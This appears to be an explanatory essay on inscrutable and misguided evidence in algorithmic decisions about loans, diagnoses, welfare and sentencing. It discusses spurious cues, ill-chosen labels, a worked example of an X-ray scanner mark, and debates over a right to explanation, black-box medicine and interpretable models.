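# Inscrutable and misguided evidence in AI decisions, and why it is hard to oversee

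## What inscrutable and misguided evidence are

Banks, employers, hospitals, benefit offices and courts use computer systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment, a payment or a longer sentence. Many of them use machine learning, in which software derives a rule for scoring people from records of past cases instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. The score then serves as evidence, as when a high estimated risk of default gives a bank a reason to refuse a loan.

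The evidence behind an AI decision is *inscrutable* when the people who need to check it cannot follow or examine how the data led to the conclusion. It is *misguided* when it does not properly support the conclusion, because the system relied on a false cue, received a wrong input or aimed at a poorly chosen target. Either fault can occur without the other, but they often occur together, and inscrutability then makes the error hard to find.

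### From records to a score

A bank that wants to predict which applicants will default gathers records of past borrowers. Each record holds *features* x, such as income and earlier arrears, and a *label* y, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict. Here y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. A model is a function f that turns x into a score f(x) between 0 and 1. *Training* is the search for a version of f whose scores are close to the labels. The software measures the gap for each record with a loss function ℓ(y, f(x)), which is near zero when the score is close to the label and grows as the score moves away from it. It then adjusts the numbers inside the model, of which there may be millions, to reduce the average loss.

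This procedure does not determine how the model arrives at its scores. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the software finds. Some of those functions amount to memorising the past borrowers. Developers guard against that with a *held-out test*. They set aside a random part of the records before training, then measure the trained model's accuracy on it. A model that has only memorised its training records will do badly on this test. But because the split is random, both parts come from the same bank and the same years and reflect the same clerks' habits, so the test only measures performance on records similar to the training records.

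The last step is to set a *threshold*. For example, the bank might refuse everyone whose score exceeds 0.2. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of loans to people who won't repay, but also turns away more people who would have. Someone at the bank has to decide which mistake is worse, because training cannot settle that.

### The map of 2016 and its revision

The terms "inscrutable evidence" and "misguided evidence" come from *The ethics of algorithms* (Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues, 2016), a survey that sorts the ethical problems of algorithms into six types. It starts from the sequence just described, in which an algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion, and the conclusion then triggers or motivates an action. Three of the six types concern the quality of the evidence. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* restates them in nearly the same words.

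- *Inconclusive evidence*: statistical methods produce knowledge that is probable but always uncertain, and a correlation may be too weak a basis for acting. The resulting problem is unjustified action.
- *Inscrutable evidence*: it is reasonable to expect the connection between data and conclusion to be intelligible and open to scrutiny, and in large systems it often is not. The resulting problem is opacity.
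- *Misguided evidence*: a conclusion can only be as reliable, and as neutral, as the data behind it. Programmers know this as "garbage in, garbage out". The resulting problem is bias.

Two more types, unfair outcomes and transformative effects, concern what the actions do to people and to society. The sixth, traceability, is the difficulty of finding the cause of a harm and who should be held responsible for it. The survey separates the quality of evidence from the fairness of the outcome because a decision can be unfair even when the evidence for it is conclusive, open to scrutiny and well founded.

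Five years later an overlapping team revised the survey. Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *The Ethics of Algorithms*, searched the literature from November 2016 to March 2020, narrowed 4,891 papers down to 118, and kept the six types. They mostly added mechanisms. Under inconclusive evidence they discuss apophenia, the habit of seeing patterns where none exist, which large datasets encourage because they contain so many chance connections. They argue that collecting enough data won't solve the problem, since more data can also mean more false patterns. Under inscrutable evidence they add malleability, meaning that a company can continually reprogram a system, so an outsider who has understood it once must start again. They also treat transparency as a condition that can help or hinder other goods, rather than an end in itself, and argue that disclosing too much detail can make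 a system more opaque. Under misguided evidence they describe "bias by proxy". A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for another. A lender that deletes ethnicity from its records may still hold postcodes, from which a model can in effect recover it.

The 2016 survey classifies spurious correlations as inconclusive evidence and keeps "misguided" for flawed or biased data. A *spurious correlation* is roughly a pattern that holds in the training data but for no reason that will hold elsewhere. The survey's classification makes sense if the complaint is that someone acted on a correlation without establishing a cause. It is less convenient for anyone checking a decision, because a conclusion based on a false pattern, like one based on a false record, lacks the support it seems to have. Below, "misguided evidence" therefore covers both, and "inconclusive" refers to the uncertainty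 that even good evidence leaves. For example, if 20 of every 100 borrowers with a score of 0.2 do default, and for reasons that will persist, the score is inconclusive about any one of them but not misguided.

### Three ways for evidence to go wrong

The simplest fault is a **wrong input**. Even an excellent model can be given a record that is false, out of date or about somebody else. An accurate record can also leave out something that matters. Tsamados and colleagues give the example of systems that predict patients' outcomes from vital signs and past success rates but do not account for the will to live. An input can also become wrong when a system is used in a new setting. A tool built at a research hospital may be designed around staff and equipment that a rural clinic lacks.

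A **spurious cue** is harder to define. In statistics a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, which usually means that it arose by chance or that a third factor caused both variables. Suppose that a bank has one branch in a rich town and one in a poor town, and that in both towns applicants with a phone contract are slightly more likely to repay. In the rich town 95 of 100 applicants with a contract repay, against 810 of 900 without one (95% against 90%). In the poor town the figures are 540 of 900 and 50 of 100 (60% against 50%). When the two branches are pooled, the pattern reverses, and 63.5% of those with a contract repay, against 86% of those without. A model that isn't given the town will mark applicants down for having a phone contract. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and Tsamados and colleagues list it among the ways in which data mislead.

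Yet the statistical definition does not fully capture what makes a cue bad. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so the correlation between them is spurious in the textbook sense, but it is stable, and a model could predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they read on the subject, only 12 defined spuriousness by causation. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to carry over to new data. Other reasons were that the cue was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it was harmful (80), or that a human would not use it (53); some papers gave several reasons. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) formally defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute that is not predictive of the label,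 but it does not specify where, or for whom, the attribute fails to predict the label.

The definition used here, about reasons that will hold elsewhere, belongs with the 126. It has a difficulty that Bell and Wang stress. No correlation survives every conceivable change of circumstances, so a critic who calls a cue spurious must say where it needs to hold. For a decision system, that is usually the places where the system will be used and the people it will be used on.

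*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *shortcut* for cases where a model relies on a spurious correlation instead of the feature that matters. Its toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, size (the moons were smaller) or position, and it used position. It did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects. All three rules get the same score on a held-out test from the same source, so no score on that test could have revealed which one the network had learned.

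An **ill-chosen label** misleads in a different way, because the model may predict exactly what its makers trained it to predict. Institutions often can't record the outcome they care about, so developers substitute one they have data on. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes how the British welfare department wanted to detect fraud but labeled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy. Fraud requires intent, and the label also counted honest mistakes. Similarly, employers train on past hiring decisions because nobody can measure which applicants would have done well, and a health system may use costs in place of needs. Held-out tests don't reveal the problem because developers score the model against the same substitute, so a model that is poor at finding fraud can still score very well.

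Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, identify five sources of bias in such target variables. Bias can arise even when the label is correct. In child welfare, a call about a family may lead to an investigation, which may bring help that prevents harm. The records then show no later harm for that family. A model trained on those records will rate similar families as low risk and, as Coston and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, screen out the families most likely to benefit. The screener needs to know what would happen to a family without an investigation, but the label records what happened after past decisions.

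Coston's 2026 paper offers a partial check. Name one or more acceptable stand-ins for the true target, Y₁ to Yₘ (for university admissions, say, later grades and employment), and one quantity Ỹ that the system has no business predicting, such as race. Adjust the scores to suit each outcome in turn, and compare the average losses. The system passes if

E[ℓ(Ỹ, f(X))] > E[ℓ(Yⱼ, f(X))] for every j,

that is, if its scores fit the forbidden quantity worse than they fit each of the acceptable ones. In her admissions example the test cleared the algorithm with respect to gender and failed to clear it with respect to race. A failure to clear is inconclusive, since the test can miss a valid model. It also looks only for the wrong target that somebody thought to name.

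The repair depends on the fault. If one person's record is wrong, a clerk can correct it. If the model relies on a spurious cue, the developers need different data or a different model, and the people already harmed may be scattered and unaware of each other. If the label is bad, the developers have to ask what they meant to predict and whether anyone can predict it.

### Why the evidence can be hard to read

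Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and states deliberately keep systems secret. Most people lack the technical skill to read code or a statistical model. And some opacity comes from machine learning itself and its scale. Even with a full printout of a network's millions of internal numbers, an expert could not tell why it scored one applicant at 0.3.

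These kinds of opacity call for different responses. Disclosure removes secrecy, and a hired expert makes up for missing skill, but neither does much about scale. Burrell's distinction also shows that inscrutability depends on the reader. The engineer who wrote a rule with six terms may understand it easily, while the applicant it turned down may not, either because the company will not show it to her or because nobody has explained it in words she can use. This is why the definition at the start refers to those who need to check the evidence.

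A conclusion can be correct even when its basis is opaque. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye. In internal testing, it correctly identified the person's recorded sex in 86.5% of cases, although clinicians know of no distinct feature that separates male from female retinas. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at the task. The photographs therefore contain information about sex, but nobody can say for certain what that information is.

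The model deserves some trust because its predictions can be checked against independent information about sex, and because Korot and colleagues also tested it on 252 photographs from a separate eye hospital. It was 78.6% accurate on those photographs overall, 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% where disease affected the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina. Its predictions are therefore sound evidence within the limits that testing revealed. Few decisions about people can be checked this cleanly, because an institution cannot know whether the people it rejected would have repaid a loan or done well in a job.

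Evidence can also be misguided without being inscrutable. A welfare office could publish a fraud score that any claimant can add up on paper, but the score would still be misguided if the label it was based on counted accidental paperwork errors as fraud.

| | Sound | Misguided |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | A short list of rules that predicts default from verified income and recent arrears, and that holds up among the bank's own applicants | A points score for welfare fraud, simple enough to add up by hand, whose label counts honest mistakes as fraud |
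| **Inscrutable** | The retinal model of Korot and colleagues, for healthy eyes | A large network that diagnoses pneumonia from a mark left by the scanner |

### A worked example: the scanner mark

The bottom right cell worries people most, and an example with invented numbers shows how such evidence can pass inspection. A hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and keeps back 1,000 images for testing, half of which show pneumonia. One of the hospital's scanners prints a small mark in the corner of its images, and staff mostly use that scanner for the sickest patients. As a result, the mark appears on 475 of the 500 images with pneumonia and is absent from 475 of the 500 without, so it agrees with the diagnosis in 950 of the 1,000 images.

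Suppose the model has learned to use only the mark, so it labels every marked image pneumonia and every unmarked image healthy. It scores 95%, but it misses the 25 patients who have pneumonia and no mark, and it raises a false alarm for the 25 who have healthy lungs and a mark. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the subgroup where it does worst, is zero. A second model that uses the appearance of the lungs, and is right 90% of the time with or without the mark, would get about 45 of those 50 cases right. It would also work equally well at any hospital with similar patients and images. But it scores five points lower on the held-out test, so a developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick the wrong one.

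At a second hospital the mark has nothing to do with disease. Say that it appears on a share p of all images, sick and healthy alike, and that half the patients again have pneumonia. The model is right about a sick patient with probability p and about a healthy one with probability 1 − p, so its accuracy is

½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

whatever p may be. It has become a coin toss. The fall would be less visible on a ward where pneumonia is rarer. If one patient in ten has it and one image in ten carries the mark, the model is right in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of cases, which sounds respectable until one notices that it finds only a tenth of the patients with pneumonia, and that calling everybody healthy would be right 90% of the time.

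The example simplifies a real finding. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three institutions. Their model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient.

In the invented hospital, all the inputs are accurate and every label is correct. The only fault is that the model relies on the mark, and the evidence of this is already in the test set. Anyone who sorted the 1,000 results by whether the mark agreed with the diagnosis would find that the model was right in all 950 cases where they agreed and wrong in all 50 where they didn't. But someone would have to suspect the mark before sorting the results this way. With a readable model, they could see that the rule uses only the mark. With a network of millions of numbers, they would have to think of the mark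 themselves, among all the things that differ between one X-ray and another. If the mark had agreed with the diagnosis in all 1,000 images, as position did for the stars and moons, sorting would have revealed nothing, and only images from elsewhere would have helped.

### Who oversees such a system

*Oversight* means checking whether a decision is based on evidence that should count. Several people could oversee the X-ray model, and they do not all need to see the same things.

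The developers have the model, the data and the test results, but they may not know which scanner goes to which patients on the wards, or why. They need images from other hospitals and somebody who knows what the mark is.

A radiologist who reviews the model's output sees one image at a time. At the first hospital the output is right 19 times out of 20, so she is likely to come to trust it. Tsamados and colleagues call people's tendency to set aside their own assessment in favour of a computer's *automation bias*. To notice the problem, she would need some sign that the result for this image is based on the corner and not on the lungs.

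An outside auditor who is allowed to submit images to the network can learn a lot about it without understanding how it works. The auditor can erase the mark from an image, submit it again, and see whether the diagnosis changes. But the auditor has to think of the mark first, and secrecy may prevent them from getting permission. The Council of Europe notes that disclosing code is not enough to ensure ethical behaviour, and regards auditing by the organisation itself, regulators or researchers as a precondition for verifying that a system works correctly.

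A regulator deciding whether hospitals may buy the model needs to know where the training images came from, how the hospital obtained the labels, and how accuracy varies between sites and groups of patients. Tsamados and colleagues report a proposal to give every dataset a datasheet, like those electronics makers supply with components, but found that such documentation was uncommon and had no agreed format.

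A court may not review a missed diagnosis until years later. It needs the image as the model received it, the score, the threshold and the version of the model in use at the time of the diagnosis. If the company has since updated the software and kept no copy of the old version, nobody can rerun the case.

The patient is in the worst position to catch the error, because she has only her own image and result and cannot see the pattern across patients that would expose it. To object effectively, she would have to know that software had read her X-ray, that its output affected her treatment, and that the output depended on a mark in the corner of the image. The hospital cannot tell her about the mark if nobody there has found it.

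## Arguments over whether the evidence must be open to inspection

The hospital in the X-ray example could not tell its patient about the scanner mark, because nobody there knew of it. Writers on the ethics of algorithms disagree about whether the hospital wronged her by using a model its staff could not understand. Some think it owed her reasons for her diagnosis. Others think thorough testing would have been enough, and still others think the hospital should have bought a model its staff could understand. They also disagree about who is to blame for the opacity, and about whether institutions should base decisions on predictions about individuals.

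### A right to reasons

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model that scored teachers, and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation. She treats a right as a limit on decision makers' discretion. To establish one, she must show that the limit protects an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, that it does so better than the alternatives would, and that nobody could reasonably refuse the burden it imposes.

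She has in mind an interest in *informed self-advocacy*. People need to be able to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives to meet those rules, and get mistakes corrected. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. She includes private employers and lenders, since few people can do without jobs or credit. She argues that such power is legitimate only if people can adapt to the institution's rules and challenge its errors. Opaque software and opaque bureaucracies both threaten these abilities, so her argument applies equally to each.

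People can sometimes contest a decision with evidence of wrongdoing alone, but many would probably need an explanation too. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint with only this evidence and no explanation from any employer. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that many other applicants with the same evidence would have complained. Suppose a woman learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score. She probably doesn't know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She needs to know why the employer thought the score relevant before she can dispute its use.

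For this reason Vredenburgh asks institutions to state the rule they applied and why they think it appropriate. To help people plan, she also wants them to say what generally causes the outcome the rule rewards, such as what makes borrowers repay. She doesn't ask them to explain how the computer arrived at one applicant's score.

The main objection is that adequate explanations would put too great a burden on institutions. An explanation that most people can follow may leave out whatever mattered in their case, while one fitted to each person would require the institution to collect more data on everybody and document every step. Vredenburgh answers that institutions owe only a high-level description of their rules, along with free experts, such as caseworkers in a welfare office, who can help people use it. Her example is an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by assuming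 that people earned their income evenly across the year, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could correct the mistakes without knowing how the software had handled their own files.

The fault in the Australian system was a rule that can be stated in one sentence, and its designers knew the rule. The X-ray model is a harder case. If asked for a high-level description, the hospital would sincerely reply that the model looks for signs of pneumonia, and would cite the model's 95% accuracy as the reason for using it. The patient would have a rule, a reason and perhaps an adviser, but would know nothing about the mark. Vredenburgh accepts that a simplified account of a complex model can give people an illusion of understanding. When the stakes are high and a decision distributes harms or entitlements, she would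 forbid opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to conform to the rules. She would accept more abstract explanations when a decision distributes benefits. It isn't clear where a diagnosis fits in this scheme, since patients don't conform their behaviour to a diagnosis.

### Whether there is an explanation to give

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that institutions could provide the explanations such a right demands. On her account, explaining a decision requires at least naming a factor without which it would have gone the other way. She points out that it is an open question whether anyone can reliably find such factors for a large model's decisions. She also argues that it is not enough for an explanation to exist in principle if nobody can reach it, because people want explanations they can use.

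Even correctly naming the factor behind a decision may not be enough. Suppose a bank says it refused a mortgage because the applicant had no long-term loan history. She may reasonably ask why that counted. Loan history could matter because it shows how responsibly someone borrows, or merely because it correlates with wealth, which is arguably a less fair basis. Taylor says the applicant wants a *reason*, in the sense that a person has reasons for acting, and that it may make no sense to ask a machine for one.

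Vredenburgh's version of the right partly avoids this difficulty, because it is a right to the bank's reasons, and a bank has staff who can give reasons. But if the bank let the training software choose which features to use, the only reason its staff can give may be that loan history predicted default in the training records, which would also be true of any spurious cue.

Taylor recommends that we judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a lender's software consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify a political response, even if no one can explain how it does so. She admits that it is unclear how well this approach can protect interests such as a person's control over her own life. Some outcomes are also impossible to observe. The X-ray hospital could follow up its patients and count the missed cases of pneumonia, but a bank cannot see whether the people it refused would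 have repaid their loans.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation*. They consider several versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of one bureaucratic decision and a right to an explanation of a whole automated system, and argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision about an individual, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. This last claim depends on how many bad decisions go undetected for lack of an explanation. These are hard to count because nobody records an error they haven't detected.

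Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, examine *counterfactual explanations*, which are statements such as "a loan would have been approved if income were $5,000 higher". These are easy to compute and understand, and they are useful for *recourse*, which means getting a better decision next time. Huang and Grote are more pessimistic about *contestability*, for which a person needs enough information to demand that the institution revoke the decision it has already made. Suppose the bank's file wrongly records a missed payment. Raising the applicant's income by $5,000 might be the smallest change that would get her loan approved, so the explanation mentions income, and she looks for a better-paid job without learning of the false entry. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model.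 That would help an applicant who already suspects the missed payment, but a patient would still have to think of asking about the scanner mark.

### What decision makers owe before anyone asks

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, think that the debate over explanation has focused on the wrong duty. A judge who decides bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant by deciding that way, even if she openly tells him she did so. They argue that she owed him *due consideration*, a way of deciding that responds properly to his moral claims, and that relying on a black box often prevents decision makers from giving it.

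Grant and colleagues use "black box" to mean a system that can represent a very wide range of relationships between inputs and outputs, that uses a great many inputs, and whose rules the people relying on it are not in a position to know. Those rules include ones that apply only to rare cases. For example, a court's risk model might rate anyone called Aloysius as extremely dangerous. The name is so uncommon that a summary of the model's general behaviour would leave the rule out, but the court would still have a reason not to use the model. They point out that their account may therefore require more than Vredenburgh's, for which a description of the general rules is enough.

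The obvious reply is that a court shows defendants the most consideration by predicting as accurately as it can, and that black-box models are often the most accurate. Grant and colleagues partly agree, since a court that knowingly used random scores to decide whom to detain would wrong the people it detained. But they give three reasons why a court may still owe defendants something other than the model with the best test result.

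The first is that test results may not carry over to real use. A model with many inputs is more likely to be affected by errors in the records, and a flexible model more easily picks up patterns that exist only in its training data. One résumé screener learned to favour applicants called Jared, presumably because the company that supplied the data once had a star employee of that name. Such a pattern is hard to notice when nobody can read the model's rules.

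Their second reason concerns evidence that the model ignores. Suppose a defendant has a long criminal record, and a neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his behaviour and that surgeons have since removed it. A risk score that was not designed to use such testimony will still rate him as dangerous, and a judge who followed it would treat him unfairly, however accurate the score is on average. This is a good argument against following any score blindly, but a weaker one against black boxes in particular, because a three-line rule that counts past arrests would make the same mistake. Grant and colleagues say that opacity makes this worse by hiding which evidence the model uses, but a list of the model's inputs would be enough to show the judge that the score could not have reflected the tumour.

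The third reason is that some evidence should play no part in a decision even when it predicts well. An employer should not reject applicants because of their race, even if average performance differs between groups. Removing race from the records leaves its proxies in place, and flexible models are good at finding them. Amazon abandoned a hiring system after discovering that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". A readable model shows people which features it uses, though they still have to judge whether each one is acceptable.

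The same concern arises when software also decides how to treat people. An employer that has promised a new post to an employee should give that promise weight when it fills the post. If software fills the post under rules that ignore the promise, the employee would not get the consideration she is owed, and designers cannot anticipate every claim of this kind.

All these reasons can be outweighed. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers may make a particular black box transparent enough to remove the objection to it.

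### The complaint of a double standard

Human decision makers are hard to inspect too. Psychological research, beginning with studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, casts serious doubt on whether people can observe their own reasons for acting. Doctors misread test results because they forget how rare a disease is, and employers are swayed by race without noticing it. If opacity counts against software, it seems to count against judges and loan officers as well, and hardly anyone wants to stop relying on them. Taylor says that a right to explanation would subject institutions to more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries or bank managers. Karlan and Kugelberg object that defenders of such a right ask for more justification of automated decisions than they do in similar areas of science policy.

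Vredenburgh can accept much of this, because the right she defends binds human institutions too. She also denies that the demand is new. British guidance on workplace discipline, for example, already calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action.

Grant and colleagues agree that their argument gives us some reason not to rely on human judgment. But they maintain that the case against black boxes still holds, because there is a third option, a *readable model*, whose whole calculation a person can follow. They add that people may have some limited ability to examine which evidence they are responding to, which would make the human expert less opaque than the network. Other writers point to scale. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants she handles, whereas a bank can apply the same faulty model to all its applicants.

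The double-standard complaint is an effective reply to anyone who would replace a well-tested network with an untested human, but a weak one to someone who proposes a readable model that is accurate enough.

### Whether a good record is enough

The best-known argument for doing without explanations comes from medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it helps. They rely on evidence that patients who take these drugs do better. Theories about how treatments work have often been wrong and have led doctors to use treatments that harmed people. London concludes that we should ask for careful evidence of a diagnostic model's accuracy, and that preferring a less accurate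 model because it can be explained may harm patients. According to both Taylor and Grant and colleagues, London holds that doctors do not fail their patients when they cannot explain methods that nobody in medicine understands.

Grant and colleagues note that Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), finds it worrying that people attach so much importance to interpretability without an adequate grasp of what the word means. She argues that people want it as a means to other goals, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a belief, which they can often achieve more directly. For example, a company can check whether its software treats women worse by comparing its results for women and men.

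Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, list four things that could justify trust in an opaque medical system: verification and validation of the software, results that hold up when conditions vary, a history of successful use, and experts' knowledge of the field. They also insist that a reliable output does not settle what a doctor should do for the patient.

According to Huang and Grote, the usual machine-learning test, which measures accuracy on held-out cases, gives a good estimate of accuracy in use if there are enough held-out cases and if the cases met in use come from the same distribution, meaning that the same patterns occur with the same frequency. Under these conditions, the estimate is good whether or not anyone understands the model.

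The model's accuracy fell from 95% to 50% at the second hospital because the scanner mark breaks the second condition. When the test data contain the same false cue as the training data, a model that relies on that cue scores well. More images from the first hospital would only make people more confident in the 95% figure.

The comparison with aspirin also fails here. A drug trial assigns treatment at random, so other differences between patients are unlikely to explain the result, and the drug acts through human biology, which stays the same when a patient changes hospitals. The X-ray model relies on how one hospital allocates its scanners. A trial at that hospital might show that the model helps patients, but the result would no longer hold if the hospital moved its scanners.

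A defender of testing can fairly reply that the hospital ran a poor test. With 200 images from the second hospital, half of them showing pneumonia, the developers would have expected about 190 correct answers and found about 100. This small test would have exposed the fault without anyone looking inside the network, but only if the second hospital uses its scanners differently. Suppose it also sends its sickest patients to a scanner that prints the mark, so that the mark appears on 90% of the images with pneumonia and 10% of those without. The model would then score 90%, and the developers would conclude that it had passed an independent test. To choose a revealing test site, they would need some idea of what might be wrong, and looking inside the model is one way to get it. Huang and Grote report that some researchers value explanations mainly as a check of this sort, and think that better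 data preparation, or software that flags unfamiliar inputs, does more good.

### Readable models and their cost in accuracy

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, disputes that people must choose between an accurate model and one they can understand. She first criticizes *post hoc explanations*, which a separate method produces after the model has decided. An explanation that matched the model in every case would amount to the same model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation will sometimes be wrong, and the person reading it can't tell when. Mathematicians have since proved limits on several of these methods. Rudin also argues that for tables with meaningful columns, such as age, income and number of arrests, simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones if the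 data is properly prepared. If both claims are true, people who make high-stakes decisions from such data usually gain nothing by using a black box.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It may draw on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that software derived from records in Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for

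- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that these three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS.

Anyone can check the list against a case and quickly find things to object to. It predicts an arrest for an 18-year-old man with a clean record but not for a woman of the same age and record. It also predicts an arrest for a 23-year-old man with two prior offences, but not once he turns 24, even if nothing else about him has changed. A defence lawyer could raise both points in court. Readers can also see that the list predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. The list may be as misguided as COMPAS, but people can more easily argue about it.

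The strongest objection to requiring inspectable evidence is that black boxes are sometimes more accurate. Grant and colleagues cite a system that beat radiologists at predicting breast cancer from mammograms, and nobody can write a short list of rules about the millions of pixels in an X-ray. Rudin's claim about accuracy is mainly about tabular data, where Grant and colleagues consider the evidence favourable to her. They cite her work and a 2022 study of public-policy data by Bell and others as signs that the accuracy gap between black boxes and interpretable models may be insignificant in many contexts, and add that even simple linear models often outperform human experts.

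However, losing even one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more mistakes in every 100,000 decisions. Whether that loss is "insignificant" enough to accept depends on who suffers from the mistakes and whether anyone corrects them. Vredenburgh also warns against banning complex models outright, because an accurate one can help distribute benefits more fairly.

Measured differences in accuracy can also overstate a black box's advantage. The X-ray model that relied on the mark had a five-point lead over the one that used the lungs, and lost all of it at the second hospital. Part of a black box's lead on a held-out test may therefore come from exploiting patterns that won't hold in other data. Comparing the two kinds of model on data from a different source would give a fairer estimate.

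### Opacity as somebody's choice

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that describing machines as mysterious excuses their owners too easily. Organisations build or buy software for a purpose. Before they use it, somebody decides that it is fit for that purpose, and must have some grounds for thinking so. Others can examine those grounds even if no one can follow the calculation. He concludes that no system is wholly inscrutable, and that opacity comes from the power a system's controllers have over the people it affects.

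Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without following its calculations. One is to examine its design by asking who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, and how they know the finished product meets those requirements. Engineers in safety-critical fields already write *assurance cases*, documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. The other is to measure the system's inputs, outputs, and effects on people. Engineers can also build any computer system so that its operators can reproduce a past decision exactly. Kroll calls it malpractice when operators should be able to do this but can't.

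Kroll is skeptical of individual explanations and prefers validation. He thinks explanations can make a wrong answer sound plausible, and that they leave out effects on whole groups. A lender's model might rely on a correlation between dressing well and repaying loans, but good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and he expects a proper review to reject such a model.

But the reviewers could reject it only if they knew it was using clothes. The X-ray developers could have answered most of Kroll's design questions honestly, and their file would have looked respectable, because they wanted to detect pneumonia, trained on real patients with correct labels, and kept back 1,000 images for a test. Kroll would say that a competent team tests a medical device outside the hospital where it was trained, and that failing to do so was negligent. That seems right as a judgment about responsibility,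 and it answers anyone who says the harm was nobody's fault. But it does not remove the opacity that Burrell attributed to the scale of machine learning, so a team can do everything its profession expects and still not know which cue its model relies on.

Kroll concedes that the people who need design records for a review generally can't get them. His remedy therefore depends on an authority that can demand the records and will act on what it finds.

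### When better evidence would not help

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2024) dispute an assumption shared by everyone discussed so far, that an institution may act on a prediction about a person if the prediction is good enough. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. Developers promise that such systems will be more accurate, fairer and more efficient than what they replace. Wang and colleagues examined eight consequential examples and concluded that the same objections applied to all of them, and that redesign would not easily remove those objections.

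Some of their objections concern misguided evidence, such as ill-chosen labels and training data about people unlike those the institution decides about. Another objection is that an institution can't tell from a prediction alone what to do. For example, a model may correctly identify the students most likely to drop out without showing what would keep them enrolled. They also argue that many events in people's lives are hard to predict with any method, so the institution is acting on weak evidence even when that evidence is open to inspection.

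The bank from the first section shows what weak evidence can mean. If it refuses everyone who scores above 0.2, about four of every five people it turns away near that threshold would have repaid, even if its scores are accurate. A readable model with no spurious cues would produce the same result.

The natural objection is that the bank still has to decide somehow, and getting rid of the software may bring back worse predictions made by people. Grant and colleagues cite a large body of research in which statistical methods outperform expert judgment. Wang and colleagues respond that developers should have to show that a system does no harm before anyone uses it. Institutions can also reduce their need to predict. A college could offer tutoring to every student, and an agency with too few places could hold a lottery among those who qualify. Vredenburgh similarly suggests, at the end of her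 defence of explanations, that when people are desperate for advice on how to qualify for something, the real problem may be that there are too few ways to get it.

This does not work everywhere. A hospital can't use a lottery to diagnose pneumonia, and a lender that stops estimating risk will probably charge everyone more. The argument is strongest where predictions are weak and the institution could help more people instead of ranking them.

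### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about values, such as how much accuracy to give up so that people can understand decisions about them. But each position also depends on claims researchers can check.

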